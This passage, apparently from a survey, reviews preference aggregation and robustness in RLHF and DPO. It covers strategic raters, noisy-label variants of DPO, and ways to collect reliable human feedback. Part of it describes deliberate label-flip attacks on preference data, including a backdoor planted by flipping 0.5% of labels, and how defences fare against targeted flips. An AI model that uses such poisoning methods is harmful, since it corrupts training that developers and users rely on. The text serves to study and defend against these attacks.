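*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that one person can do this even under methods designed for raters with different preferences. A rule is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. In one example, a method chooses the answer with the highest total value to two raters. The first rater cares only about feature 1 and the second only about feature 2. Answer A has features (0.5, 0.5), so it is worth 0.5 to each rater. Answer B has features (0.75, 0), so it is worth 0.75 to the first rater and nothing to the second.

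With honest votes, A wins by 1 to 0.75. The first rater then votes as though feature 2 were bad, with weights of (1, −1). A's total falls to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, so B wins and the first rater gains 0.25. In a more extreme example, one strategic rater among many reduces average satisfaction almost to zero by exaggerating a feature that nobody cares about.

A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with k raters, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total value to the raters in the worst case. For example, each rater might have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, but all of them might share a second choice worth just under 1 to each. The shared choice yields a total of nearly k, while any one favourite yields about 1.

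The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed rater or choose between only two fixed answers. With k raters, following one yields only 1/k here, and two fixed answers may both be nearly worthless. Choosing at random among such rules does no better in the worst case. With 100 raters the guarantee is only 1%, although following any one rater would lose little if most of them agreed.

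The main example in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) is random dictatorship, which picks a rater at random and follows their ranking. Raters gain nothing by lying because their ranking counts only when they are picked. In the rice example, the rule selects A 60% of the time and B 40%. With five raters, each can shift an answer's probability by at most 20 percentage points, but a rater whose favourite answer is terrible still gets it selected a fifth of the time.

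Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that estimates how much each rater values each feature, then takes the median across raters for each feature. Suppose five raters' weights on some feature are −1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. If the last rater claims a weight of 100 instead, the average rises from 0.3 to 20.1, but the median stays at 0.5. To allow for uncertainty in the estimates, the method then chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data.

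It is approximately strategyproof. Leaving out constants and logarithmic terms, the limits are

gain from lying ≤ κ · √(d/n)
loss of average satisfaction ≤ √(d/k) + κ* · k · √(d/n)

where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons from each rater. κ and κ* are larger when a rater's comparisons give less information about the behaviours the model could learn. Halving the possible gain from lying requires four times as many comparisons per person. Adding raters shrinks the first part of the loss but increases the second, so doubling their number also calls for four times as many comparisons from each.

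The guarantees depend on strong assumptions. Every rater's values must be a weighted sum of known features, the developer must know which votes came from whom, and the model must be able to adjust each feature independently of the others. The lie in the two-rater example worked because the two features were linked in the available answers. Features are often linked in a chatbot's answers too, since adding detail usually adds length.

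The median is still sensitive when raters are almost evenly split. If three raters weight a feature at 1 and two at −1, the median is 1, but if one of the three honestly switches to −1, the median does too. Nash learning may also offer some protection against strategic votes. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) reports a proof by Korkmaz that the version with a KL penalty is approximately strategyproof, though the result depends on the form of the penalty.

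### One shared reward or several?

The rankings in the rice example do not show which answer would satisfy the five raters most. Suppose everyone values their favourite at 1 and their last choice at 0. A then averages 0.6. If the three raters who like brevity value B at v, B's average is 0.4 + 0.6v, so B is better when v is above one third and A is better when it is below, even though the votes are the same in both cases.

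One shared reward pools everyone's votes, so there are more of them to outweigh a mistake. It also helps keep answers consistent when they should not depend on the user's taste, such as answers about a drug dose or a request for a weapon. But a shared reward that follows the average or the majority can sacrifice a few people's important needs for the mild convenience of many, as with the Pell Grants.

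MaxMin-RLHF protects minorities by maximising the satisfaction of whichever person or group is worst off. In the rice example, it would choose B for any v above zero, because A leaves two raters with nothing. The result therefore depends on a small group by design. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a rater can exploit the rule by pretending to be worse off than they are.

Protecting minorities also takes better data. Halpern and colleagues point out that with only one comparison per person, a developer cannot tell a population that doesn't care from one split evenly between strong opposing views. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough, provided the developer records that they came from the same person.

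Halpern and some of the same colleagues have developed another approach, which fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the recorded vote shares. Two models would be enough for the rice example. One, with a weight of 60%, would rank the answers A, B, C, and the other, with a weight of 40%, would rank them B, C, A. A chatbot could then offer both answers, alternate between them or let the user choose.

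Personalisation goes further and would give all five raters their first choice. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) describes a growing body of work arguing that a single combined preference is not enough when users disagree systematically. Because one person supplies too few votes to train a reward model, most methods learn shared components from everyone and then estimate how much each user cares about each component. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) do this without knowing which rater cast which vote, though they tested it on simulated control tasks, not language models. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes using personal reward models as members of a jury that makes shared decisions and changes over time.

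With personalisation, a mistaken vote mostly affects the person who cast it, but the answers that person gets may then depend on a few clicks. Personalisation also makes it easier to give people what they approve of even when it harms them. Under a personal reward, the targeting of gullible users in Williams and colleagues' simulations would count as a success. Halpern and colleagues also mention the risk of reinforcing a user's existing views, which has led some researchers to call for limits on personalisation.

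All these methods assume that votes express real preferences, which Ghafouri and colleagues dispute. Their objection applies especially to personal rewards, because there are few other votes to average out a passing impression.

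## Can training be made less sensitive to bad labels?

Voting rules determine how to weigh honest votes against one another, but some stored labels are wrong. A rater may misclick, or a program may save two answers in the wrong order. Several research groups have changed the DPO loss to reduce the harm from such labels. They usually test a change by flipping a known share of the labels in an existing dataset and training on the result.

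### How much damage wrong labels do

Randomly flipped labels do moderate damage until they become very common. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) randomly flipped labels among 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, which an AI judge had labeled. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on this data and compared its answers with those of a model trained by DPO on the unaltered labels. If the flips did no harm, the win rate would be 50%. DPO's win rate was 45.9% with 10% of the labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) measures win rates against the model before preference training. On Anthropic's data, DPO's win rate fell from 85.4% with no flips to 80.4% with 20% of the labels flipped and 69.8% with 40%.

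Labeling errors that follow a pattern are worse than random ones because they can add up instead of cancelling out. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters ranked two answers correctly 63.3% of the time after DPO with no flipped labels, 62.3% with 10% flipped at random, and 57.0% with 40%. When the flips depended on the answers' lengths, flipping 10% lowered accuracy to 51.7%, barely better than guessing.

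Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, also made label errors depend on content. They calculated each comparison's flip probability from traits such as length, and flipped every label whose probability exceeded 0.8. The table shows the results for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with ordinary DPO. HH Golden is a version of Anthropic's data in which the better and worse answers differ sharply. The win rate is how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before DPO.

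| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback accuracy | UltraFeedback win rate | HH Golden accuracy | HH Golden win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.0% | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 60.1% | 93.5% | 34.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 56.4% | 83.5% | 30.0% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 64.7% | 73.3% | 21.1% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 64.4% | 58.6% | 26.9% |

Accuracy and win rate can respond differently to flipped labels. On HH Golden, flipping the first 10% of labels lowered accuracy by 5 points but win rate by 53. On UltraFeedback, accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing while the win rate partly recovered.

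### Label smoothing

Label smoothing treats no label as certain. Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, described a version called conservative DPO in 2023. The developer assumes that a share ε of the labels is wrong. Let p = σ(βq) be the probability that the model assigns to the recorded preference, where q is again how much more the model favours the preferred answer than the reference model did. The loss for one comparison becomes

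loss = −(1 − ε) log p − ε log(1 − p)

The second term penalizes the model for being too sure that the label is right. With ε at 10%, the two losses compare as follows:

| Model's probability for the label (p) | Ordinary DPO loss | Smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.69 |

The ordinary loss keeps falling as the model's confidence, p, rises, but the smoothed loss is lowest at 90% and returns to its starting value at 99.9%. The model can still learn strong preferences. With β at 0.1, a p of 90% means the odds between the two answers have changed by a factor of about 3.5 billion.

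Smoothing also reduces the effect of a flip, which changes a label's push by 1 − 2ε, or 0.8 in this example, instead of 1. But it weakens correct labels too, and *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows that the smoothed loss is biased. Suppose everyone prefers A to B, but 10% of a large number of votes are flipped. Ordinary DPO fits the recorded 90%, while conservative DPO fits 82%, which is further from the true 100%.

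Conservative DPO has had mixed results in tests. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, it did worse than ordinary DPO even though it used the true flip rate. When 30% of the labels were flipped, its win rate was 29.9%, compared with 34.5% for ordinary DPO. In Xu and colleagues' UltraFeedback test, its win rate stayed at 66% or more throughout, but its accuracy fell nearly as far as ordinary DPO's.

### Correcting for a known error rate

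Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proposed robust DPO, which subtracts the expected effect of the errors:

loss = [−(1 − ε) log p + ε log(1 − p)] / (1 − 2ε)

If labels flip at random with probability ε, this loss on average equals the ordinary DPO loss on the correct labels. In the example with unanimous raters, it recovers the true preference of 100%.

The correction needs more data. For log-linear policies, the guarantee requires about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as clean labels would, where ε is the error rate. That is 1.6 times as many at an error rate of 10%, about 6 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

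Robust DPO also gives each label more influence. It adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to every label's push, however well the model already fits the label. Flipping one label therefore changes the push by 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.25 when the error rate ε is 10% and 2.5 when it is 30%. Because each label has more influence, the method makes training less sensitive to random errors only if there are enough of them, scattered randomly enough, to cancel out.

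In one test, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews after flipping each label with a probability of 40%, then scored the reviews with a sentiment model. Training on clean labels gave a score of 0.99. With the flipped labels, robust DPO also reached 0.99, compared with 0.88 for ordinary DPO and 0.83 for conservative DPO. When the researchers trained a separate reward model instead, both remedies raised the score from 0.78, to 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the correction.

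They also trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue data, assuming an error rate of 10%. Robust DPO improved the win rate by 51% over the starting model, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for conservative DPO. In Luo and colleagues' test with 30% of labels flipped at random, robust DPO recovered only about a third of the loss, raising the win rate from 34.5% to 40.0%.

### Estimating which labels are wrong

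Conservative and robust DPO apply one error rate to every label. Xu and colleagues' method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), gives each comparison its own flip probability, ε_i:

loss = −log[(1 − ε_i) p + ε_i (1 − p)]

A small statistical model predicts ε_i from the answers' lengths, how predictable their text is to the language model, and the gap between the scores the language model gives them. Training alternates between this predictor and the language model. It starts with the predictor because neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they fit individual errors.

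This loss gives surprising labels less push than ordinary DPO does. With ε_i at 10%, a label to which the model gives a 12% probability has a push of 0.43 instead of 0.88, and a label at 1% has a push of 0.07 instead of 0.99. If ε_i is above 50%, training pushes the model toward the opposite label.

With 40% of the labels flipped, FA-DPO kept the small Pythia model's accuracy at 70.8% on UltraFeedback and 98.8% on HH Golden, and raised Llama 3.1 8B's win rate on UltraFeedback from 56.1% to 68.5%. But the artificial errors suited the method because they followed a fixed rule based on the kind of traits the predictor examines. This may explain why accuracy on UltraFeedback was higher with 40% of the labels flipped than with 10%. Xu and colleagues made the task somewhat harder by letting the predictor use only length.

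The closest test of natural errors was training on the two datasets without adding any flipped labels. On UltraFeedback, FA-DPO raised accuracy from ordinary DPO's 68.2% to 73.1%, but the win rate stayed at about 67%. On HH Golden, where ordinary DPO was already 98.9% accurate, FA-DPO raised both measures by less than 2 points.

Luo and colleagues' own method, RW-DPO, does not need a list of traits. It starts with ordinary DPO, reduces the weight of labels that the trained model strongly contradicts, and repeats. With 10% to 30% of labels randomly flipped, its win rate was 53% to 55%, better than ordinary DPO on clean labels. However, it found only about 30% of the flipped labels, and at least half of the labels it discounted were correct. It also slightly beat ordinary DPO when no labels were flipped, so undoing the artificial errors cannot be its only benefit.

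Luo and colleagues proved that one vote contains too little information to do much better on divided questions. Suppose a developer knows exactly how opinion splits on a pair, and a given vote is equally likely to be intact or reversed. Even the best guess about which it is will be wrong with probability

1 / (1 + e^|d|)

where d is the gap between the two answers' true scores. This is simply the minority's share: 40% when opinion splits 60 to 40, and 10% when it splits 90 to 10.

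### Allowing for a range of preferences

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO-PRO, which treats the recorded share of votes as uncertain. If a share m of raters prefers A, the method trains on the least favourable share within a certain range:

worst-case share = m ± √(ρ · m(1 − m))

The developer chooses ρ, which sets the width of the range. The sign is minus when the model currently favours A and plus when it favours B. The result always stays between 0 and 1.

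Suppose six raters in ten prefer A and ρ is 0.1. Training then treats the share who prefer A as about 45% while the model favours A and 75% while it favours B. Either way, training pushes the model towards indifference, where it settles if this pair is considered alone. With nine raters in ten for A, the model settles at about an 80% preference for A. At this ρ, a majority smaller than about 65% creates no preference, which would prevent a modest lean among raters from becoming a strong preference in the model.

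DPO-PRO needs several votes per pair or a graded score from an AI judge. With a single vote, m is 0 or 1, so the square root is zero and DPO-PRO is identical to ordinary DPO. It would change nothing on data like InstructGPT's, which mostly has one vote per comparison, unless the developer smoothed the labels first.

Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback, using preference probabilities from a reward model. They mixed each probability with its reverse to simulate errors. With 30% noise, ordinary DPO won 28.2% of comparisons against the dataset's preferred answers, while the best version of DPO-PRO won 27.8%. This contradicts their statement that DPO-PRO did better than its rivals at every noise level on the measures that used a reward model. DPO-PRO did lead without noise and with 60% noise, but 60% noise reverses the majority preference, which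 gives an advantage to any method that learns less from the labels.

In a second test, Llama 3 8B wrote formulas for deciding which people in a maternal health programme should receive phone calls, and an AI judge again supplied the preferences. With 30% noise, DPO-PRO had a win rate of 63.9%, compared with 45.0% for ordinary DPO. Without noise, DPO-PRO did much worse than ordinary DPO, with a win rate of 35.3% compared with 55.0%.

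### Defending against a limited number of deliberate flips

An attacker can choose which labels to flip. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) assume that the attacker may flip any K labels and may know how the defence works. The defender has only the altered dataset and an upper limit on K, with no clean labels for comparison.

Their defence builds on their earlier result that flipping a label shifts a log-linear policy's gradient by a fixed amount. The size is the same whichever answer the label favours, so the defender can calculate it before training. One method, Trim-K, deletes the K comparisons whose labels could shift the gradient most, without guessing which labels are false. A softer version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight.

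For a dataset of N comparisons, Yang and colleagues proved that

error in the gradient ≤ cost of trimming + K · δ / (N − K)

where δ is the largest shift that any remaining label could cause. The cost of trimming is the change that deleting comparisons would cause even if nobody had attacked, and it is at most 4βK/N. The other term limits the effect of the flips that remain. Under further assumptions, the trained policy also stays within a fixed distance of the one that clean labels would have produced. The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker flips more labels than the defender allowed for.

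The main experiment used 160,000 comparisons from Reddit, with 30% of the labels flipped. The policy was log-linear and used fixed text features from a small language model, so the researchers did not fine-tune a full language model. The table shows the KL divergence between each policy and one trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels. Some versions penalize moving the weights away from those of the reference model.

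| Method | Random flips | Flips causing the largest shifts | Flips chosen to reach a target policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Ordinary DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Robust DPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Robust DPO worked best against random flips when it used the true error rate, but under the targeted attack it ended up much further from the clean policy than undefended DPO. Trim-K worked well when the attacker flipped exactly the labels that Trim-K deletes. Against the targeted attack it did worse than no defence, because it removed only 42% of the flipped labels and discarded many honest ones. Most of the protection in that case came from the penalty.

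These defences also have the drawback of moving the policy even when nobody attacks. If the defender expects 48,000 flips and there are none, Trim-K moves the policy by 0.018 and the softer version by 0.007. The penalty alone moves it by 0.069, which is further than ordinary DPO moved when 30% of the labels were flipped at random.

The penalty can also make results worse when an attack is small. Yang and colleagues ran further tests with targeted attacks of different sizes, using 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets. When the attacker flipped 5% of the labels, every version with the penalty ended up further from the clean policy than undefended DPO did. These versions beat undefended DPO on all three datasets only when the attacker flipped 20% or more. Yet Pathmanathan and colleagues created a backdoor by flipping only 0.5% of the labels.

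### What the tests covered

None of these methods has been shown to work on a large commercial model, and nearly all the evidence comes from artificial errors.

| Method | Language models tested | Errors tested |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | Up to 8 billion parameters, as a comparison for other methods | Mostly artificial |
| Robust DPO | GPT-2 Large and Llama 2 7B | Artificial flips in film reviews; an assumed 10% error rate in Anthropic's data |
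| FA-DPO | Pythia 1B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B | Artificial flips based on content; UltraFeedback and HH Golden without added flips |
| RW-DPO | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Artificial random flips |
| DPO-PRO | Phi-3-mini and Llama 3 8B | Artificial noise in AI-generated preferences |
| Trim-K | None; small policies using fixed text features | Artificial random and targeted flips |

### Wrong majorities and honest minorities

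No one can tell from the votes alone that the majority is wrong. In Luo and colleagues' model, assuming that every label is right can fit the data as well as assuming that every label is reversed. RW-DPO ends up treating most labels as correct only because it starts from ordinary DPO.

The remedies therefore do little about a bias that raters share. Suppose 60% of ratings favour flattery over frankness. With ε at 10%, conservative DPO fits a 58% preference for flattery, and robust DPO fits a 62.5% preference. Methods that discount surprising labels could strengthen the bias, because once a model has learned to flatter, the surprising labels are those that favour frankness.

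*Learning Where It Matters* shows this kind of reversal in an experiment with Dr. DPO, another method that gives less weight to labels the model contradicts. When labels were flipped at random, Dr. DPO was more accurate than ordinary DPO at every error rate. When flips depended on length, Dr. DPO's accuracy was 62.1% at a 10% error rate, compared with 51.7% for ordinary DPO. At 20%, it fell to 49.2%, below ordinary DPO's 54.3%, and at 40% it was 44.9%, worse than guessing.

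The majority can also be wrong on a single subject. In the tenancy example, six flips created a narrow majority for seeing a lawyer. Robust DPO would slightly strengthen this false majority. FA-DPO or RW-DPO might undo it if other legal questions had taught the model to explain rules, since the votes for seeing a lawyer would then look like mistakes. But they might also undo a correct majority, if tenants really were better off seeing a lawyer and the raters had noticed this exception.

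Honest disagreement is hard to tell apart from error. Suppose 80% of people prefer A, 20% prefer B, and one vote in ten is flipped at random. Of 100 votes, on average 18 will be honest votes for B and 8 will be mistaken ones. Discounting the votes for B would therefore affect more than two honest votes for every mistake. If 99% of people preferred A instead, about ten of every eleven votes for B would be mistakes. Discounting unusual votes is fairly safe when almost everyone agrees, but harmful when people are divided.

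Robust DPO can erase a minority view without examining individual votes. If all the votes are correct but the developer assumes a 10% error rate, the method shrinks a 20% minority to 12.5% and a 10% minority to zero. InstructGPT's agreement rate would not help the developer choose which error rate to assume, because it fits either an error rate of about 16% or a real minority of that size. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the rate by testing predictions on held-out labels, but those labels contain the same mixture of mistakes and dissent.

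Conservative DPO has the opposite effect, treating a 20% minority as though it were 26%. DPO-PRO leaves the model undecided on close questions, so a narrow majority doesn't always prevail, though the minority isn't satisfied either. The median-based method for strategic raters limits how much one person can gain by lying, but it can still override an honest minority.

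## How can more reliable feedback be collected?

Developers can change the training loss to cope with votes they already have. Collecting votes carefully can prevent some bad labels and record details that no later correction can recover, such as who voted and how sure they were.

One obvious step is to ask several people about each pair of answers. Suppose each rater picks the better answer with probability p, independently of the others. The majority of three raters is wrong when at least two of them are, so

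error = 3(1 − p)²p + (1 − p)³

| Chance that each rater is right | One vote | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 16% wrong | 7% | 3% |
| 60% | 40% wrong | 35% | 32% |
| 40% | 60% wrong | 65% | 68% |

If all disagreement among InstructGPT's raters were error, their agreement rate would imply an accuracy of 84%. Extra votes remove most mistakes at that accuracy, but at 60% accuracy it takes about 65 raters to reduce the majority's error rate to 5%. In the bottom row, a shared bias makes most raters wrong, so adding votes makes the majority wrong more often.

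*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) measured the gain from extra votes on summaries of Reddit posts. One rater's choice matched the researchers' choice 72% of the time, and the most common choice of three raters matched it 77% of the time. This is close to what the formula predicts. If raters and researchers are equally accurate, 72% agreement corresponds to an accuracy of 83%, and the most common choice of three raters would match a researcher's choice 78% of the time. Real differences in preference could produce the same figures, so the gain doesn't show that the extra votes corrected errors.

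The researchers agreed with one another on only about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion may therefore improve reliability more than collecting extra votes, though people can also talk each other into the same mistake.

Despite the gain from three votes, Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one vote per comparison to cover more comparisons. They also found that filtering the votes generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence votes improved the model less than confident ones but were still worth including, and leaving out the raters who agreed least with the others did not help.

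### Repeat votes or new prompts?

A developer who can collect 3,000 votes from raters who are right 84% of the time could label 3,000 pairs once and expect about 480 wrong labels. Labelling 1,000 pairs three times each and taking the majority vote would leave about 69 wrong labels, but the model would be trained on a third as many pairs. A reward model combines votes on similar prompts anyway, so correct votes would outweigh some of the 480 mistakes without any repeat votes.

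Most of the evidence on whether to label more items or collect more labels per item comes from other tasks. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that labeling more items once each is the best way to find the more accurate of two binary classifiers (programs that sort items into two classes). *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that this holds for large enough budgets and under particular assumptions, and that the best split between items and labels per item depends on what the labels are for.

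*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar pattern for labels of people's emotions. On one dataset, the first additional vote on an item reduced the error in predicting the other votes by 0.583 units, and the second reduced it by only 0.221. Spreading a fixed budget over many items did better than concentrating it on a few in all 15 settings tested, significantly so in 14.

Some purposes do require many votes per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that, for statistical tests in model evaluation, accounting for habits that each rater repeats across items raised the ideal number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on DICES, a set of safety ratings. A developer who wants to know how opinion divides on a sensitive question also needs many votes, because one vote can't show the division.

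If a developer buys repeat votes, it makes sense to keep them all. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) contrasts a hard label, which stores only the winner, with a soft label, which stores the whole split. If three of five raters prefer A, a hard label gives A a target of 100% and a soft label 60%. Soft labels preserve legitimate disagreement and have improved predictions in several settings. They also make training less sensitive to one vote. If one of the three raters switches to B, A's target falls from 100% to 0% with a hard label, but only from 60% to 40% with a soft label.

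### Recording more than a winner

When raters can only pick a winner, those with no preference must still choose, and a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. Huang and colleagues therefore advise leaderboards to ask voters how confident they are, and note that Chatbot Arena's scoring method could easily weight votes by their answers.

For training, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, propose a reward model that learns what each grade of preference means. It places cut-offs along the scale of score gaps, and the chance that a rater chooses the grade between cut-offs a and b is

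P(grade) = σ(b − gap) − σ(a − gap)

If "slightly better" covers score gaps from 0.5 to 1.5, one such vote pushes the gap towards 1, whether it starts above or below. This limits the damage a careless "slightly better" can do. In the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, every vote for an answer pushes its lead up without limit.

The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on HelpSteer2 both ways. The graded version made 282 errors on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, 35% fewer than the 433 made by plain Bradley-Terry. When it erred, it scored the wrong answer higher by 0.5 points on average, compared with 3.8 for Bradley-Terry. Part of the drop from 3.8 to 0.5 may only reflect a narrower scale, since the method penalises large cut-offs, which tends to keep the scores small.

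The results were less clear against three simpler ways of using graded votes, such as requiring a wider gap after a strong preference. The best version of the new method beat all three in seven of twelve combinations of dataset, model and test. It performed about as well with a quarter of the grades replaced by random ones as it did with clean data.

Raters use such scales differently, as the HelpSteer3 data suggested. To handle this, Stiennon and colleagues calibrated each rater separately. Raters gave their confidence on a nine-point scale, and the researchers worked out the minimum confidence at which each rater could be expected to agree with them 80% of the time. They used these thresholds to choose reliable comparisons for testing reward models, not to discard training data.

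Ties are useful for similar reasons. A tie can count as half a vote for each answer, which makes the loss lowest when the two scores are equal. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) reports that mixing some tied pairs into the training data helped reward models learn. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also found benefits, but did not use human-labelled data with ties, which it describes as expensive and slow to collect.

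A developer can also ask raters to judge separate qualities of a response. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that the raters for MultiPref judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately and gave an overall preference. The dataset also records how long each judgement took, so a researcher can check whether a surprising vote reflects a concern about safety or a rushed judgement.

### Which pairs to compare, and whom to ask

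Huang and colleagues also recommend prompts that separate good models from better ones. A leaderboard could filter out uninformative prompts and send specialised ones to people with the right knowledge. They note that common topics on Chatbot Arena include poetry and film recommendations, where differences in taste may obscure differences between models. Their evidence for the recommendation is the stability of MT-bench, but that stability has several possible causes.

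This advice suits leaderboards better than training. A leaderboard can drop poetry and still rank models on other tasks, but a model trained without votes on poetry must rely on what it learned from other subjects.

Huang and colleagues take the idea of routing prompts to suitable people from *The Future of Open Human Feedback*, a 2025 article by Don-Yehiya and colleagues. They also cite the article for the suggestion that mediators examine crowdsourced judgements in detail, and for the advantages of open collection, which scales easily and gathers prompts and opinions from a wide range of people. Huang and colleagues did not test any of these recommendations.

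The evidence for choosing pairs carefully is more direct. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) selects the comparisons likely to teach a reward model most. In most of its tests, models learned more from each vote when the comparisons also included answers to different prompts, such as a good answer about rice and a poor one about soup, but people may find such comparisons strange. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that a method for picking informative pairs produced better data when votes were scarce.

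Expert raters can catch mistakes that ordinary raters share, such as approving a confident but false legal claim. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) studied when they are worth their higher price. It priced good labels at $1 and weak ones at 10 cents, then fine-tuned models on five tasks with known answers. Buying only weak labels worked best with $64 or less, a mixture worked best from $256 to just under $1,024, and buying only good labels worked best above that. The prices were arbitrary and the labels were not preferences, but the pattern probably holds for questions of fact. On questions of taste, an expert's preference is no more correct than anyone else's. MultiPref allows a comparison of expert and ordinary raters, because two of the four raters on each pair had a graduate degree in the relevant field and two did not.

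Checking the data can matter more than its size. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to a small starting set hardly improved the reward model, while adding comparisons curated by people and AI models improved it steadily. Fewer than 20 trained raters worked on the project for about nine months, labelling 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week at 10 to 70 cents each.

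This seems to conflict with Stiennon and colleagues' experience of filtering, where most of the comparisons they removed were still useful because they came from trained raters doing a single task under close supervision. Millions of unchecked comparisons are likely to contain far more useless ones.

### Checking a rater's work

Giving raters some of the same questions shows how much they differ. Stiennon and colleagues drew 10% to 20% of each rater's questions from a common pool and showed raters the cases on which they disagreed. Most batches also included comparisons between summaries from an early model and ones written by people. A change in how often raters preferred the model's summaries would have shown that their standards were drifting, but the rate stayed roughly constant.

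The developer can check whether raters also agree with themselves by repeating some questions to the same person, preferably days later and with the answers in the opposite order.

Golden questions are comparisons whose right answer the developer already knows, mixed in with ordinary ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies them as a way to both test and motivate raters. It gives each rater a commitment level, which is near 1 when their votes follow the answers' true quality. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) uses a similar approach to assess whether raters meet the assumptions built into reward models. Golden questions work only where the right answer is beyond dispute. If a developer uses a matter of taste as a golden question, raters who honestly disagree will look careless.

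### Estimating a user's reliability

Chatbot users write their own prompts, so a company can't easily give them golden questions or ask them to vote on the same thing twice. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) presents a way around this for chatbots that sometimes show two answers and ask which is better.

Usually both answers come from the same model. Each is then equally likely to be the better one, so a careful user and one who clicks at random both choose the first answer about half the time. Cai and Li instead take one answer from a stronger model, A, and the other from a weaker model, B. Their model of a user's behaviour is

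P(user votes for A) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

where μ is the share of votes that A would win among fully attentive users, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 (random clicks) to 1. If μ is 74%, a fully attentive user should choose A about 37 times in 50, and a random clicker about 25 times.

The method then estimates all users' attentiveness together. It starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies among users, calculates how attentive each user probably is given their votes, uses the results to improve the guess, and repeats. Votes alone cannot determine both attentiveness and μ, since 60% support for A could come from an attentive user when μ is 60% or from an inattentive one when μ is 100%. Cai and Li therefore suggest estimating μ separately by having experts label a few dozen comparisons.

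They tested the method with 400 simulated users who each cast 50 votes. A reward model supplied the attentive choices, and the rest were random. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with DPO, once on all the votes and once on only those from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. Win rates compare each fine-tuned model with the model before this training.

| Prompts | Mix of users | All votes | Most attentive 80% |
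|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Most highly attentive, a fifth mostly random | 63% | 67% |
| UltraFeedback | Attentiveness varies smoothly | 58% | 64% |
| HelpSteer3 | Most highly attentive, a fifth mostly random | 67% | 73% |
| HelpSteer3 | Attentiveness varies smoothly | 67% | 68% |

When both answers came from the same model, filtering left the win rate unchanged at 59%. Filtering by the users' true attentiveness, which can be known only in a simulation, would have raised it to 67%. Using two models that differ too much also has a drawback, because the language model learns less from pairs in which one answer is obviously bad.

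Nobody has shown that the method works on real people, whose attention varies from one question to the next. It is also biased against users with unusual preferences. If everyone casts the same number of votes and μ is the same for all, ranking users by estimated attentiveness is the same as ranking them by how often they chose the stronger model. A careful user who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers will look like someone clicking at random. The filter could then remove the people who object to a habit that most users like, such as flattery. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when μ varies, but the developer would have to know which groups to look for.

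### Limiting any one person's weight

An attentive rater can still have too much influence. Suppose 1,000 users cast 10 votes each and one enthusiast casts 2,000. The enthusiast supplies a sixth of the data, but only 0.2% if the developer counts at most 20 votes per person. A limit within each subject as well as overall would be sensible, because false votes on an obscure subject can go unopposed.

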